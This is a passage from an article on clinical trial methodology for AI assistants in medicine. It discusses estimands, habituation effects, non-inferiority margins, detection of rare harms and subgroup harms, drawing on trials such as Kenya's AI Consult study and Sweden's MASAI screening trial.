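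One of their examples is EXSCEL, a trial of the diabetes drug exenatide. In the 30 days after stopping their assigned treatment, patients had major cardiovascular events at roughly five to ten times the rate of those who continued. An analysis that stopped counting when treatment stopped would have missed those events. Similarly, if doctors in an AI trial switched off an assistant after it gave bad advice, ending follow-up then could leave the harm out of the results.

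Keene, Wright and Fletcher (2025), in *Commentary on Fleming et al*, disagree. Two of them work for drug companies and the third is a consultant to the industry. They make several points in reply:

- The treatment policy strategy estimates the effect of being assigned a treatment, not of receiving it. If a drug fails and the patient recovers on another one, the first drug gets the credit.
- An analysis can include every randomised patient without using all the data collected on each.
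- When outcomes are missing, the treatment policy strategy also needs strong assumptions, because researchers have to guess what care those patients went on to receive.
- What happens after patients stop treatment may differ between the trial and ordinary practice, so the result may not carry over.

The last point matters for AI assistants. If doctors at another hospital opened the vancomycin assistant for 40% of patients instead of 80%, its benefit might be 2.5 points instead of 5. This is a reason to report how often doctors used the assistant, while keeping the effect of offering it as the main result. An assistant that doctors find too irritating to open has failed as a product, even if its advice is excellent, and only the effect of offering it takes this into account.

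Hernán and colleagues regard the effect of following a realistic protocol as a proper target, and reject the common complaint that the effect of assignment is "biased towards the null". They define the per-protocol effect as what would happen if everybody followed the protocol, not the result among those who did. Estimating it requires adjusting for the changing circumstances that lead people to stop following the protocol. They also doubt that principal strata help decision-makers, because nobody can identify which patients belong to one. This objection is weaker when a hospital can predict which patients' doctors will use the AI assistant.

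For online therapy, where patients choose how much to use, Heinrich and colleagues consider the effect of access more plausible than the effect of perfect adherence. They also warn that excluding people who never started changes the population. An AI trial that dropped doctors who never opened the tool would change its population too, because no one could know beforehand which doctors those would be.

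Fleming and colleagues allow rare exceptions, such as ending follow-up at Ukrainian trial sites after the invasion of February 2022. The treatment could not have caused the invasion, and normal care does not take place in a war. A software update could justify a similar exception. If a developer replaced version 1.0 on a fixed date that did not depend on the trial's results, researchers could estimate the effect of version 1.0 by analysing only patients in both arms whose follow-up ended before that date. This would preserve the randomised comparison.

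### How an effect changes with use

The hundredth patient a clinician treats with an AI assistant may benefit more or less than the first. Wang and Baiocchi define four effects to describe this change. Each compares the average outcome at the same point in time under two histories of access to the tool.

| Effect | Average outcome if clinicians… | Minus the average outcome if they… |
|---|---|---|
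| Global | have always had the tool | have never had it |
| Immediate | get it now for the first time | have never had it |
| Habituation | have always had it | get it now for the first time |
| Skilling | had it until now and lose it | have never had it |

Suppose doctors who have never had a diagnostic assistant correctly diagnose 70% of their hundredth patients. The figure would be 80% if they got the tool that day, 76% if they had always had it, and 67% if they had always had it and just lost it. The immediate effect is then +10 percentage points and habituation is −4, which add up to a global effect of +6. The skilling effect is −3, meaning that using the tool has made doctors slightly worse at diagnosing without it.

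A trial that reported only the global effect would not show the decline from 10 points to 6. The effect might have declined because doctors came to trust the tool too much or began to ignore it, and Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews to find out which. A harmful immediate effect followed by improvement would suggest that doctors need practice before using the tool on real patients.

The global effect can also change for reasons unrelated to habituation, such as when doctors gain experience, the mix of patients changes, or intensive care runs out of beds. To separate habituation from these causes, Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design. Some clinicians always have the tool and some never do, while others gain or lose it at staggered times. At each point, researchers can compare clinicians who have just got the tool with those who have always had it.

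Few trials measure whether an algorithm's effect changes as people get used to it. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials of algorithm-assisted decisions, 149 of them in medicine. Twenty-one of the 274 were non-randomised before-and-after comparisons. Every trial exposed at least one person to the algorithm more than once, but only 51 (18.6%) examined whether its effect changed with repeated exposure or persisted after its removal. Wang and Baiocchi used an AI tool for the search and screening, and one person checked the extracted data, so the exact figures are uncertain.

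The Kenyan trial estimated something close to a global effect, averaged over 12 weeks. But Penda's clinics had used the first version of AI Consult since February 2024, so many control officers had probably used it before losing access. The trial would underestimate the benefit relative to never having had the tool if those officers had learned from it, and overestimate that benefit if they had come to depend on it.

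### Why randomising single decisions gives the wrong answer

In 52 of the reviewed trials, researchers randomised individual decisions, so in most of them the same person had the algorithm for some cases and not for others. Wang and Baiocchi show that this design can be biased even when doctors don't carry the advice over to control patients, because a doctor who sees the tool for half of patients gets less used to it than one who sees it for all.

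In these models, the tool recommends one of two options, and the doctor's chance of agreeing depends on past exposure. Automation bias makes doctors agree more often the more they have used the tool. With alert fatigue, they agree less often after each mistake they notice. The numbers below are invented but follow the formulas for a long trial. The tool is right 80% of the time, so doctors are right 80% of the time when they agree with it and 20% when they disagree. Each 10-point rise in agreement therefore raises accuracy by 6 points.

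| | Automation bias | Alert fatigue |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement without seeing the advice | 60% | 60% |
| Agreement at first use | 70% | 90% |
| After long use for every patient | 90% | 80% |
| After long use for half of patients | 80% | 85% |
| True global effect on accuracy | +18 points | +12 points |
| Effect the trial would estimate | +12 points | +15 points |

The trial underestimates the global effect when doctors develop automation bias and overestimates it when they develop alert fatigue. Enrolling more patients would not correct either error. Automation bias improves accuracy here only because the tool is usually right, and it also leads doctors to accept more of the tool's mistakes.

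Randomising decisions makes the results less variable, because each doctor serves as their own comparison. In simulations of automation bias, the double wedge had a smaller typical error than randomising decisions only with more than about 175 clinicians when the effect of past exposure was strong, and more than about 3,700 when it was weak. The median trial in the review had 89 clinicians. A hospital that wants only the global effect can use a simpler design, in which each doctor has the tool throughout the trial or not at all.

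### What adjustment cannot repair

Covariate adjustment would not solve the problem of randomising single decisions. Suppose a trial randomises 10,000 decisions, with the automation bias shown in the table. If we treat the decisions as independent, the confidence interval runs from about 10.1 to 13.9 points. Adjusting for covariates that explain 30% of the variation would narrow it to between 10.4 and 13.6. Both intervals exclude the true global effect of 18 points, and the adjusted one gives a false impression of greater precision.

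Adjustment can remove bias from the comparison between patients whose doctors opened the vancomycin assistant and the whole control group. This comparison is biased because doctors skipped the assistant for unstable patients. Adjusting only for kidney function would barely change the biased estimate of −8.75 points if kidney function was similar in stable and unstable patients. If researchers had also recorded how unstable each patient was before randomisation, they could compare stable patients in both arms and get −6.25 points, the correct effect of using the assistant in those patients.

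But that is still not the −5 points a hospital would gain by offering it to everyone. Zeng (2026), in *Interpreting the Estimand Framework From a Causal Inference Perspective*, notes that adding covariates to an analysis of randomised groups can make it more efficient, but the analysis still estimates the effect of assignment. A company that wants to claim a benefit from following the advice needs a design and assumptions suited to that claim, however many covariates it adjusts for.

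## What does a claim that an AI assistant is safe require?

A claim of safety needs a trial designed to support it. A trial with too few patients will probably miss any harm the tool causes. Researchers often conclude that a tool is safe because they find no statistically significant difference in harms between the two arms, but that result alone does not show that it is safe.

Suppose an AI assistant drafts discharge summaries for doctors to check and sign. It saves them time, but a summary that leaves out an instruction could send a patient back to hospital. In a trial of 400 patients, 30 of the 200 in each arm are readmitted within 30 days. The observed difference is zero, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −7 to +7 percentage points, so the assistant could be causing seven extra readmissions per 100 patients.

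### The non-inferiority margin

In a non-inferiority trial, researchers have to show that any harm is smaller than the non-inferiority margin, the largest worsening they would still accept as no important harm. They choose this margin before the trial starts, and can claim non-inferiority only if the whole 95% confidence interval is on the acceptable side of it. A tool exactly as harmful as the margin then has a 2.5% chance of passing.

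The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), whose consultation closed in May 2026, sets out this rule for drug trials. It lists "non-inferior safety" as a possible aim of a trial, which means showing that a treatment does not increase the risk of an adverse reaction by an unacceptable amount.

Suppose the hospital would accept at most two extra readmissions per 100 patients. The table shows four possible trials of the discharge assistant.

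| Patients per arm | Readmitted without it | Readmitted with it | Difference in points (95% interval) | Significant? | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 15.0% | 15.0% | 0.0 (−7.0 to +7.0) | No | No |
| 4,000 | 15.0% | 15.3% | +0.3 (−1.3 to +1.9) | No | Yes |
| 4,000 | 15.0% | 16.0% | +1.0 (−0.6 to +2.6) | No | No |
| 20,000 | 15.0% | 16.0% | +1.0 (+0.3 to +1.7) | Yes, worse | Yes |

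Three of the trials find no significant difference, but only one of them shows non-inferiority. The largest trial shows that the assistant is non-inferior and also that it increases readmissions. Both are correct because the hospital had decided to accept an increase of up to 2 points. A reader who saw only "non-inferior" would miss the increase, so researchers should always report the confidence interval too.

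If the assistant made no difference, a trial would need about 10,000 patients to have an 80% chance of ruling out a 2-percentage-point increase in readmissions. Adjusting for covariates that explain 10% of the variation in readmissions would reduce that to about 9,000.

EMA wants sponsors to justify a safety margin on clinical grounds, by explaining why patients could accept an increase in harm of that size. It strongly discourages setting or changing the margin after the trial, and considers it bad practice to choose an arbitrary margin because a trial of affordable size could meet it. Sponsors also can't justify a wider margin with advantages they only expect, although regulators can consider those advantages once a trial has demonstrated them. This rule is strict for software meant mainly to save time, but it stops developers from accepting more risk to patients in return for a benefit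 nobody has measured.

### When the margin is an odds ratio

The draft guideline also requires the margin and the summary measure to correspond. Trials that use an odds ratio should therefore specify whether the margin applies to the marginal or the conditional one. In the earlier intensive care example, half of the patients have a 10% risk of death and half have a 70% risk. If a protocol allows an odds ratio of up to 1.25, the number of extra deaths it allows depends on which of the two odds ratios the limit applies to.

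| Meaning of the 1.25 margin | Deaths without the assistant | Deaths allowed with it | Extra deaths per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 40.0% | 45.5% | 55 |
| Conditional on severity | 40.0% | 43.3% | 33 |

Under the marginal margin, the overall odds rise from 0.667 to 0.833, which is a risk of 45.5%. Under the conditional margin, the two groups' risks rise to 12.2% and 74.5%, which average 43.3%. No hospital should accept either increase, but smaller marginal and conditional margins also lead to different overall risks.

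A harmful assistant can be found non-inferior if the margin and the analysis use different odds ratios. Suppose the sponsor justifies 1.25 as a conditional margin, and the assistant raises the odds of death by 30% in both groups. Its conditional odds ratio of 1.30 exceeds the margin, but its marginal odds ratio is only 1.17. If the sponsor then compares an unadjusted odds ratio with 1.25, a large enough trial would wrongly find the assistant non-inferior. The equivalent marginal margin is 1.15, which 1.17 exceeds. Non-collapsibility makes a constant harm look smaller on the marginal scale, just as it does a constant benefit, so using the marginal odds ratio is not always cautious.

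A margin on the risk difference avoids this problem. The assistant causes 39 extra deaths per 1,000 patients, and both adjusted and unadjusted analyses estimate that number. The sponsor still has to predict the control group's risk reasonably well. A margin of 2 percentage points allows readmissions to rise from 15% to 17%, but if the control group's rate is only 4%, it allows them to rise by half, to 6%. EMA warns that a margin may no longer be appropriate if the comparator performs differently than the sponsor assumed.

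When the outcome is rare, the marginal and conditional odds ratios are almost equal, so the distinction matters mainly for common harms.

### How a badly run trial can make a tool look safe

Anything that makes the two arms more alike hides harm as well as benefit. This works against a sponsor trying to show a benefit, but it can help a harmful tool pass a non-inferiority trial. EMA calls a trial's ability to detect a real difference "assay sensitivity", and warns that a non-inferiority result may be uninterpretable if that ability is in doubt.

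A trial of an AI assistant can lose this sensitivity most simply when doctors don't use the assistant. If the discharge assistant causes three extra readmissions per 100 patients when doctors use its drafts, but they use them for only half of the patients, the trial will measure an increase of 1.5 points. That is within the margin of 2 points, but a hospital where doctors used every draft would see an increase of 3. Control doctors who write their summaries with another chatbot could hide the harm in the same way.

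The effect of offering the tool is the right main result for a hospital whose doctors would use it about as much as those in the trial did. To claim that the tool is safe, researchers should also report how often doctors used it and estimate the harm under heavier use. EMA advises against filling in missing outcomes in both arms from the same distribution, because this makes the arms look more similar.

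For several of these reasons, the agency says it is rarely acceptable to turn a superiority trial into a non-inferiority trial after it has started. Sponsors often want to do this when a trial has failed to show a benefit, and by then they may know which margin the results would meet.

### Rare harms

If a harm affects each patient with probability p, the chance that none of n patients suffers it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit is approximately 3/n. A tool that has caused no deaths among 300 patients could therefore still cause the death of one patient in 100, and 30,000 patients without a death would not rule out a death rate of one in 10,000.

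In the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, reviewers judged that the tool had caused none of the serious adverse events. Zero cases among 4,693 patients gives an upper limit of about 6 per 10,000 on the rate of such events, and allowing for the clustering of patients by clinician would raise it. The calculation assumes that the reviewers would have recognised every harm the tool caused, which is difficult if the tool wrongly reassured a clinical officer who would otherwise have referred the patient.

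Comparing all serious events between randomised arms avoids deciding what caused each one. But such events also happen without the tool, so detecting an increase requires many more patients. For a rare outcome, the standard error of the log odds ratio is about √(1/a + 1/b), where a and b are the numbers of events in the two arms. A trial of a harmless tool would need about 630 events for an 80% chance of ruling out a 25% increase in the odds. If 0.37% of patients had an event, as in the Kenyan control group, the trial would need about 173,000 patients, even without clustering.

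Covariate adjustment would barely reduce this number. Even a covariate that identified a tenth of patients as having ten times everyone else's risk would reduce it by less than 1%.

### What "safe" meant in the Kenyan trial

Fourteen patients in the AI Consult group died or went into hospital, compared with 17 in the control group. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, with a confidence interval from 0.30 to 1.94. At the control group's risk, those limits correspond to about three fewer and about three more events per 1,000 patients. The raw counts give an odds ratio of 0.82 and, if we treat patients as independent, a narrower interval of 0.40 to 1.66. The published interval is probably wider because the model allows for differences between officers and clinics.

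Agweyu and colleagues call the assistance safe in their abstract, but in their discussion they warn readers not to interpret the lack of a difference as "evidence of safety equivalence". They had not planned the comparison of deaths and hospitalisations in advance. The University of Birmingham told the public both that the tool was safe and that the study had found "no evidence of harm". The results support only the second statement, which would have been more informative with the interval included.

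To monitor safety, an independent board reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping the trial. Investigators also had to report serious events within 48 hours. This monitoring could have detected a frequent and obvious harm, but the trial could not rule out a near doubling of the odds of death or hospitalisation. The abstract should have included that limit.

The evidence on treatment failure is more precise, but it depends on the analysis. The upper confidence limit for the odds ratio was 1.08 after adjustment, but about 1.43 from the raw counts, or 1.52 with an allowance for clustering. Only the adjusted analysis would have shown non-inferiority with a margin of 1.25. Choosing that margin now would prove little, because the results of both analyses are already known.

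### Harmful advice in the clinics' records

In a separate study, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed the tool's advice in 1,469 consultations from July to September 2024, when the clinics used the first version of AI Consult. They judged that 115 of the outputs (7.8%) contained actively harmful recommendations. Of these outputs, 37 raised major safety concerns and 78 raised minor ones. The most common problem was an inappropriate medicine.

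Officers appeared to adopt the harmful advice fully in 25 cases and partly in 42. Follow-up found no resulting harm to patients, which is reassuring but limited evidence. With no harm in 67 cases, the upper limit on the rate of harm is about 4.5%. Officers used the tool in 36,670 consultations during those three months. At the same rate, they would have adopted harmful advice about 1,700 times, and up to about 75 patients could have been harmed. This estimate is rough, partly because the physicians reviewed only the longest of the tool's four types of response.

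The study had no control group, so the 7.8% does not show that AI Consult made care worse. The physicians also had safety concerns about 37% of the officers' initial notes. They judged that the tool had at least partly reduced a risk in 118 consultations, compared with 67 in which officers adopted harmful advice, but these counts don't reflect how serious each case was. The study's most worrying result may be that officers adopted 58% of the harmful recommendations at least in part, although they changed their notes in response to the tool in only 38% of all consultations.

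In the later randomised trial, reviewers judged about 4% of the outputs behind red alerts to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. This percentage is not comparable with the earlier one, because these reviewers saw only red alerts and used a different rating scale, so the difference does not show that version 2.0 was safer.

### Harm that an average hides

Some patients can be seriously harmed even when the average effect is zero, as the trial of kidney-injury alerts discussed earlier may have shown. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reports the trial's original results from six American hospitals. The alert used a fixed rule about creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, rather than AI, but like an AI alert it could affect patients only by changing what clinicians did.

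Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients with the alert and 20.9% of those without it had worsening kidney injury, needed dialysis or died. The risk ratio was 1.02, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.13. The pattern of deaths differed between teaching and non-teaching hospitals. The teaching-hospital counts below are the totals minus the non-teaching figures.

| | Deaths with the alert | Deaths without the alert | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
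|---|---|---|---|
| Four teaching hospitals | 213 of 2,680 (7.9%) | 232 of 2,585 (9.0%) | 0.89 (0.74 to 1.06) |
| Two non-teaching hospitals | 59 of 379 (15.6%) | 33 of 386 (8.6%) | 1.82 (1.22 to 2.72) |
| All six | 272 of 3,059 (8.9%) | 265 of 2,971 (8.9%) | 1.00 |

With the alert, the non-teaching hospitals had about 27 more deaths than expected from their control groups' death rates, and the teaching hospitals had about 27 fewer, so the two differences cancel out almost exactly.

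The harm deserves to be taken seriously. A difference this large between the two types of hospital would be unlikely by chance (P = 0.001). The researchers had planned to examine each hospital separately, and they added a formal test for differences between hospitals before the alerts began at the sites where harm later appeared. The death rate in the non-teaching control group matched the rate at those hospitals two years before the trial, so it was not unusually low. Adjusting for patients' characteristics lowered the risk ratio from 1.82 to 1.58 (1.08 to 2.31), which suggests that chance imbalance explains only part of the increased risk.

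But the researchers grouped the hospitals by teaching status only after seeing the results. Six hospitals can be split into two groups in 31 ways, and the most striking of 31 comparisons will often have a small P value. The test across all six hospitals, which did not depend on any grouping, gave P = 0.05. Only two of the hospitals were non-teaching, so anything else those two had in common could explain the difference. The researchers also looked for a mechanism, such as extra intravenous fluids or too many other alerts, and found none.

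Other studies don't settle whether the alerts increased deaths. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, a later trial, cites a 2015 trial in which alerts increased dialysis among patients on surgical wards. That result concerns a different harm and a different subgroup, so it doesn't confirm the finding on deaths. According to the meta-analysis *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, most studies found no effect on mortality, although alerts were linked to more dialysis.

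Wilson and colleagues describe their subgroup results as hypothesis generating, which seems right, but their claim that the assumption of minimal risk "proved incorrect" is too strong. The true risk ratio is probably closer to 1 than the estimate of 1.82 is, because researchers tend to notice a subgroup when chance has exaggerated its effect. A non-teaching hospital should still be reluctant to switch on this alert. Since the trial found no overall benefit, even weak evidence of extra deaths is a good reason to wait for another trial.

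The trial's safety board reviewed the data four times but did not look at the hospitals separately, so it could easily have missed the problem. Adjusting for hospital would not have revealed it either. *Covariate Adjustment for Time-Restricted Marginal Win Statistics in Randomized Trials* included hospital among its covariates when it reanalysed the trial, but still estimated one average effect across all six hospitals.

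To claim that a tool is safe in small hospitals, a developer has to enrol enough patients there. The non-teaching hospitals contributed about an eighth of the patients, so if their risks were similar to those in the whole trial, the confidence interval for their risk difference would be about 2.8 times as wide. Before the trial, researchers should choose the few groups in which harm is most plausible and set a margin for each. They can then check other subgroups for warning signs without treating every sign as a discovery.

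### A planned test in breast screening

Sweden's MASAI trial set a non-inferiority margin in advance. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. In the AI group, software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them. This goes somewhat further than giving advice, since the software could remove the second reader. The AI reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%, but fewer readings could have meant more missed cancers.

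The primary outcome was interval cancer, meaning cancer that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The AI was non-inferior because the top of that interval, an 18% increase, was within the 20% the margin allowed.

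The result was close to the margin even in a trial of about 106,000 women. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, and The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports group sizes of 53,043 and 52,872. The usual formula for a risk ratio reproduces the published confidence interval from these raw counts, so covariate adjustment can have had little or no effect on it. With two more interval cancers in the AI group, the upper limit would have been 1.21, above the trial's margin.

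A 20% increase would be about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women. The raw counts give an interval from about 70 fewer to 28 more. Anyone deciding whether to adopt the software can judge whether 28 more would be acceptable in return for the time it saves radiologists.

The trial supports the claim that AI does not increase interval cancers by as much as 20%, but it did not show that AI prevents them. Lund University announced "fewer missed cancer cases" and 12% fewer interval cancers. The count was lower, but the confidence interval includes an 18% increase.

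The university also quotes the study's leader, Kristina Lång, as saying that the trial demonstrated clinical safety. That is a reasonable description of the interval cancer result, which met a margin set in advance. Screening also correctly cleared the same share of women without cancer in both groups, 98.5%. But screening detected 29% more cancers in the AI group, and some of those might never have caused symptoms. Treating such cancers would harm women without benefiting them, and the interval cancer rate does not measure how often that happened.

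## How have published trials of clinical AI been analysed?

Covariate adjustment played little or no part in MASAI's main result. Nobody seems to have counted how many other trials of clinical AI adjust for covariates or name an estimand, although several teams have reviewed the field.

### What the reviews counted

The most recent review, *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, covers 73 trials published between 2022 and April 2026. The median trial had 100 participants. The reviewers scored 74 reports of these trials against CONSORT-AI. Only 17 reports (23%) gave full details of the algorithm's version, and nine (12%) cited CONSORT-AI. No report fully explained how the researchers handled poor or missing input data.

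In *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care*, Ong, Ang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 31 trials with about 1.69 million patients, 1.55 million of them from a single trial of AI stethoscopes. Twenty-two trials found a significant benefit on their main outcome, but that outcome usually measured a step in care, such as the time needed to read a scan. The reviewers judged only seven trials at low risk of bias.

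The results of the cardiovascular trials were reported as odds ratios, risk ratios, hazard ratios, rate ratios and differences in seconds, several without a confidence interval. To combine trials with yes-or-no outcomes, Ong and colleagues calculated risk ratios from the event counts. This puts the trials on one collapsible scale but discards any covariate adjustment in the original analyses.

In an older review, *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*, Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues (2024) found that 20% of 65 trial reports gave the algorithm's version, about the same share as in the 2026 review. The newer trials look far worse on other items, but mainly because the 2026 reviewers scored more strictly. For example, 98% of the older reports described how the AI was fitted into the clinical setting, compared with 28% of the newer ones.

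None of the three reviews lists estimands or covariate adjustment among the items it collected. Martindale and colleagues scored trials against the general CONSORT 2010 checklist, which covers the reporting of any adjusted analyses, but a trial without one could still get full marks. It is therefore unknown what share of AI trials adjust for covariates or report conditional odds ratios. Future reviewers could record both when extracting data.

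This gap matters more because the trials are so small. With 50 patients in each arm, half of whom have the outcome, the confidence interval for the risk difference extends about 20 percentage points either way, so any precision gained from covariate adjustment would be valuable.

### Practice in medicine at large

Reviewers have counted how often trials of other treatments adjust for covariates. Thompson, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating relative risks and risk differences in randomised controlled trials*, examined 308 trials published in four leading medical journals between 2018 and March 2023. All had a yes-or-no main outcome and reported a risk ratio or risk difference. About half (49%) reported an adjusted estimate.

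In 213 of the trials, researchers used a method of randomisation that balanced the arms on certain covariates, which the analysis should then take into account. Half of those trials adjusted for all of these covariates, 8% for some and 21% for none. Thompson and colleagues could not tell whether the remaining 20% had adjusted for them.

The adjustment method was unclear for 39% of the adjusted risk differences. Of the 56 with a clear method, 12 came from standardisation, the approach in the FDA's six steps.

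Thompson and colleagues found that adjustment made the standard error larger about as often as it made it smaller. Shao and colleagues found that adjustment reduced the variance for yes-or-no outcomes by a median of 4.6%, which is a reduction of only 2.3% in the standard error. Rounding could hide a difference this small in Thompson and colleagues' results, because they had to calculate standard errors from published confidence intervals. If an interval runs from 0.65 to 0.98, rounding to two decimal places can change the calculated standard error by 3% in either direction. Shao and colleagues had individual patient data, so their estimate is more reliable. Some of the published trials may also have adjusted only for covariates such as the hospital, which might barely predict the outcome.

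Thompson and colleagues left out trials that reported only odds ratios, for which the choice between marginal and conditional effects matters most. A survey suggests that many statisticians misunderstand that choice. In *Current practice on covariate adjustment and stratified analysis*, Wei, Mozumder and colleagues (2025) asked 122 statisticians, mostly from drug companies, whether adjusted and unadjusted analyses target the same estimand in non-linear models such as logistic regression. The survey ran in June and July 2023, just after the FDA issued its guidance. Sixty-nine respondents (57%) answered yes and 47 (39%) answered no.

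"Yes" is the wrong answer if the adjusted result is the odds ratio taken directly from the regression, although someone thinking of standardisation could defend it. The survey reached respondents through professional contacts, so they were not a random sample. But they design and analyse trials for a living, and 60% knew of no guidance on the subject from their employer. Teams testing hospital software are unlikely to understand it better.

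### Four recent trials

The papers from four recent trials, which are not a representative sample, show how much the analyses vary.

- Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested a chatbot at two Chinese hospitals. It interviews patients and gives the specialist a referral report before the consultation.
- Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, tested short lessons on how to use a similar chatbot. It advises patients directly, so it is not an assistant to a clinician.
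- Paul Lukac and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, compared two AI scribes, which record a visit and draft the doctor's note, in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025).
- Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, had health workers in Nigeria write a care plan for each patient and then revise it after feedback from a large language model (LLM).

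| Trial | What chance decided | Main outcomes | Effect measure | Baseline covariates | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues | Which patients used the chatbot (2,069 analysed) | Consultation length, ratings of coordination and communication | Difference in means, as a percentage of the control mean | Not used in the main comparison | Shorter consultations and better-rated care |
| Li and colleagues | Which people had the lessons (2,113 analysed) | Awareness of health needs, scored from the conversation | Difference in means | Not used for the main outcome | The lessons raise awareness, and the chatbot outperforms usual care |
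| *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* | Which of 238 doctors had either scribe or neither | Change in the logarithm of time spent on notes | Difference in that change, which converts to a ratio | Three, balanced by the randomisation | Scribes may save time and improve well-being |
| Abaluck and colleagues | Which of a patient's two plans the physician rated first | Errors and likely harm in the plan, treatment that did not fit test results | Mainly risk differences within patients | Each patient serves as their own control | Modest and mixed benefits |

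None of the articles by Tao, Li and Abaluck and their colleagues names an estimand. Abaluck and colleagues come closest, because they publish the equation they fitted and define each outcome. Readers can reconstruct much of the estimand in the other two articles, but have to work out from the flow charts how each trial handled events after randomisation. Tao and colleagues, for example, left out 69 of the 2,138 randomised patients because those patients opted out or were removed.

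None of the four trials has patients' health as its main outcome. An earlier trial did, although the serious events it measured are rare. In *Computerised interpretation of fetal heart rate during labour (INFANT)*, Brocklehurst, Field and colleagues (2017) randomised women in labour at 24 maternity units to care with or without software that helped interpret the baby's heart trace. Their main outcome included stillbirth, early death and brain injury.

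### Covariates collected but not used

Tao and colleagues recorded each patient's age, sex, education, income and medical specialty. They tested whether these differed significantly between the groups, which CONSORT advises against, and examined the effect in subgroups. But they used unadjusted two-sample tests for the main comparison.

Consultations lasted an average of 3.14 minutes with the chatbot and 4.41 without it. The published standard deviations imply a confidence interval of 1.00 to 1.54 minutes for the difference of 1.27 minutes. Dividing its limits by the control mean gives almost exactly the published interval for the percentage reduction, 22.7% to 34.8%, which confirms that the analysis did not adjust for covariates.

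The result is still valid, because the researchers randomised individual patients. They could probably have made it more precise by comparing patients who saw the same doctor, since some doctors talk for longer than others and most of the 111 specialists would have seen patients from every group. The benefit is so clear that the extra precision would not change the conclusion, but in a trial of 100 patients it could.

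Li and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, urban or rural setting and type of health problem when they compared conversation lengths, but not when they analysed their main outcome. They don't explain why in the article.

The outcome in the scribe trial is the change from each doctor's earlier note-writing time, which is a crude form of baseline adjustment. A change score always subtracts the whole baseline value, while ANCOVA estimates how much of it to subtract. If the baseline and follow-up measurements have the same variance and a correlation of ρ, then compared with an analysis that ignores the baseline, the variance of the estimated effect is multiplied by 2(1 − ρ) for a change score and by 1 − ρ² for ANCOVA.

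| Correlation with baseline | Ignoring the baseline | Change score | ANCOVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

Each doctor's writing time is probably stable, so analysing the change score should lose little precision here. For a survey score that fluctuates, such as burnout, analysing the change score could easily be less precise than making no adjustment. Researchers can also fit ANCOVA to the change score, which gives the same treatment effect as fitting it to the final value.

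Taking logarithms also changes the estimand from a difference to a ratio, so the trial estimates a percentage saving for a typical doctor. A hospital that wants to know the total hours saved needs the difference in average minutes, which depends more on the slowest writers.

### Claims that the randomisation doesn't support

Tao and colleagues report a 113% increase in doctors' ratings of the referral report's help with coordinating care, from 1.73 to 3.69 on a five-point scale. The percentage depends on the arbitrary choice to number the scale from 1. If the scale ran from 0 to 4, the same answers would give an increase of 268%, although the difference would still be 1.96 points. The comparison also favoured the intervention, because the control group's report contained only the patient's age and sex.

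Tao and colleagues also found that participating doctors saw 15% more patients per shift than doctors outside the trial. They matched the two groups on specialty, seniority and similar characteristics, but doctors were not randomly assigned to take part, so the participants may already have been faster or busier before the trial.

A third group of patients used the chatbot with help from staff. Tao and colleagues call the two chatbot groups' outcomes equivalent because the differences were not significant, but they give no equivalence margin. The conclusion is still reasonable for consultation length, because the confidence interval for the difference is narrow, from about −0.30 to +0.24 minutes.

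The problem is more serious in the trial by Li and colleagues, where both groups used the chatbot and randomisation determined only who had the lessons first. The lessons raised the awareness score from 2.34 to 2.95, a difference far too large to be due to chance in a trial of more than 2,000 people. But the trial cannot show what the chatbot itself achieves. Li and colleagues based their claim that it outperforms usual care on 110 recorded consultations from clinics and 110 from a telemedicine site. These involved different patients, and the researchers acknowledge that the consultations were easy to tell apart from the chatbot's conversations.

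### Two care plans for one patient

Abaluck and colleagues worked in two private clinics in Kano, where 21 community health extension workers saw 660 patients between January and May 2025. These workers have a three-year diploma and are often the main provider in rural public clinics. Each visit had six steps:

1. The health worker examined the patient and wrote a plan with a provisional diagnosis, tests and prescriptions.
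2. The LLM processed the plan and returned written feedback.
3. The health worker revised the plan or left it unchanged. There was now an unassisted plan and an assisted one.
4. A physician examined the same patient independently and provided the treatment. Neither of the health worker's plans affected the patient's care.
5. Research staff offered patients with relevant symptoms extra tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia.
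6. With the results available, the physician rated both plans, labelled A and B at random, without being told which was which.

For 59 of the patients, academic physicians also rated the plans from the written records.

The main analysis uses the equation

Yᵢₖ = aᵢ + βk + cAᵢₖ + εᵢₖ

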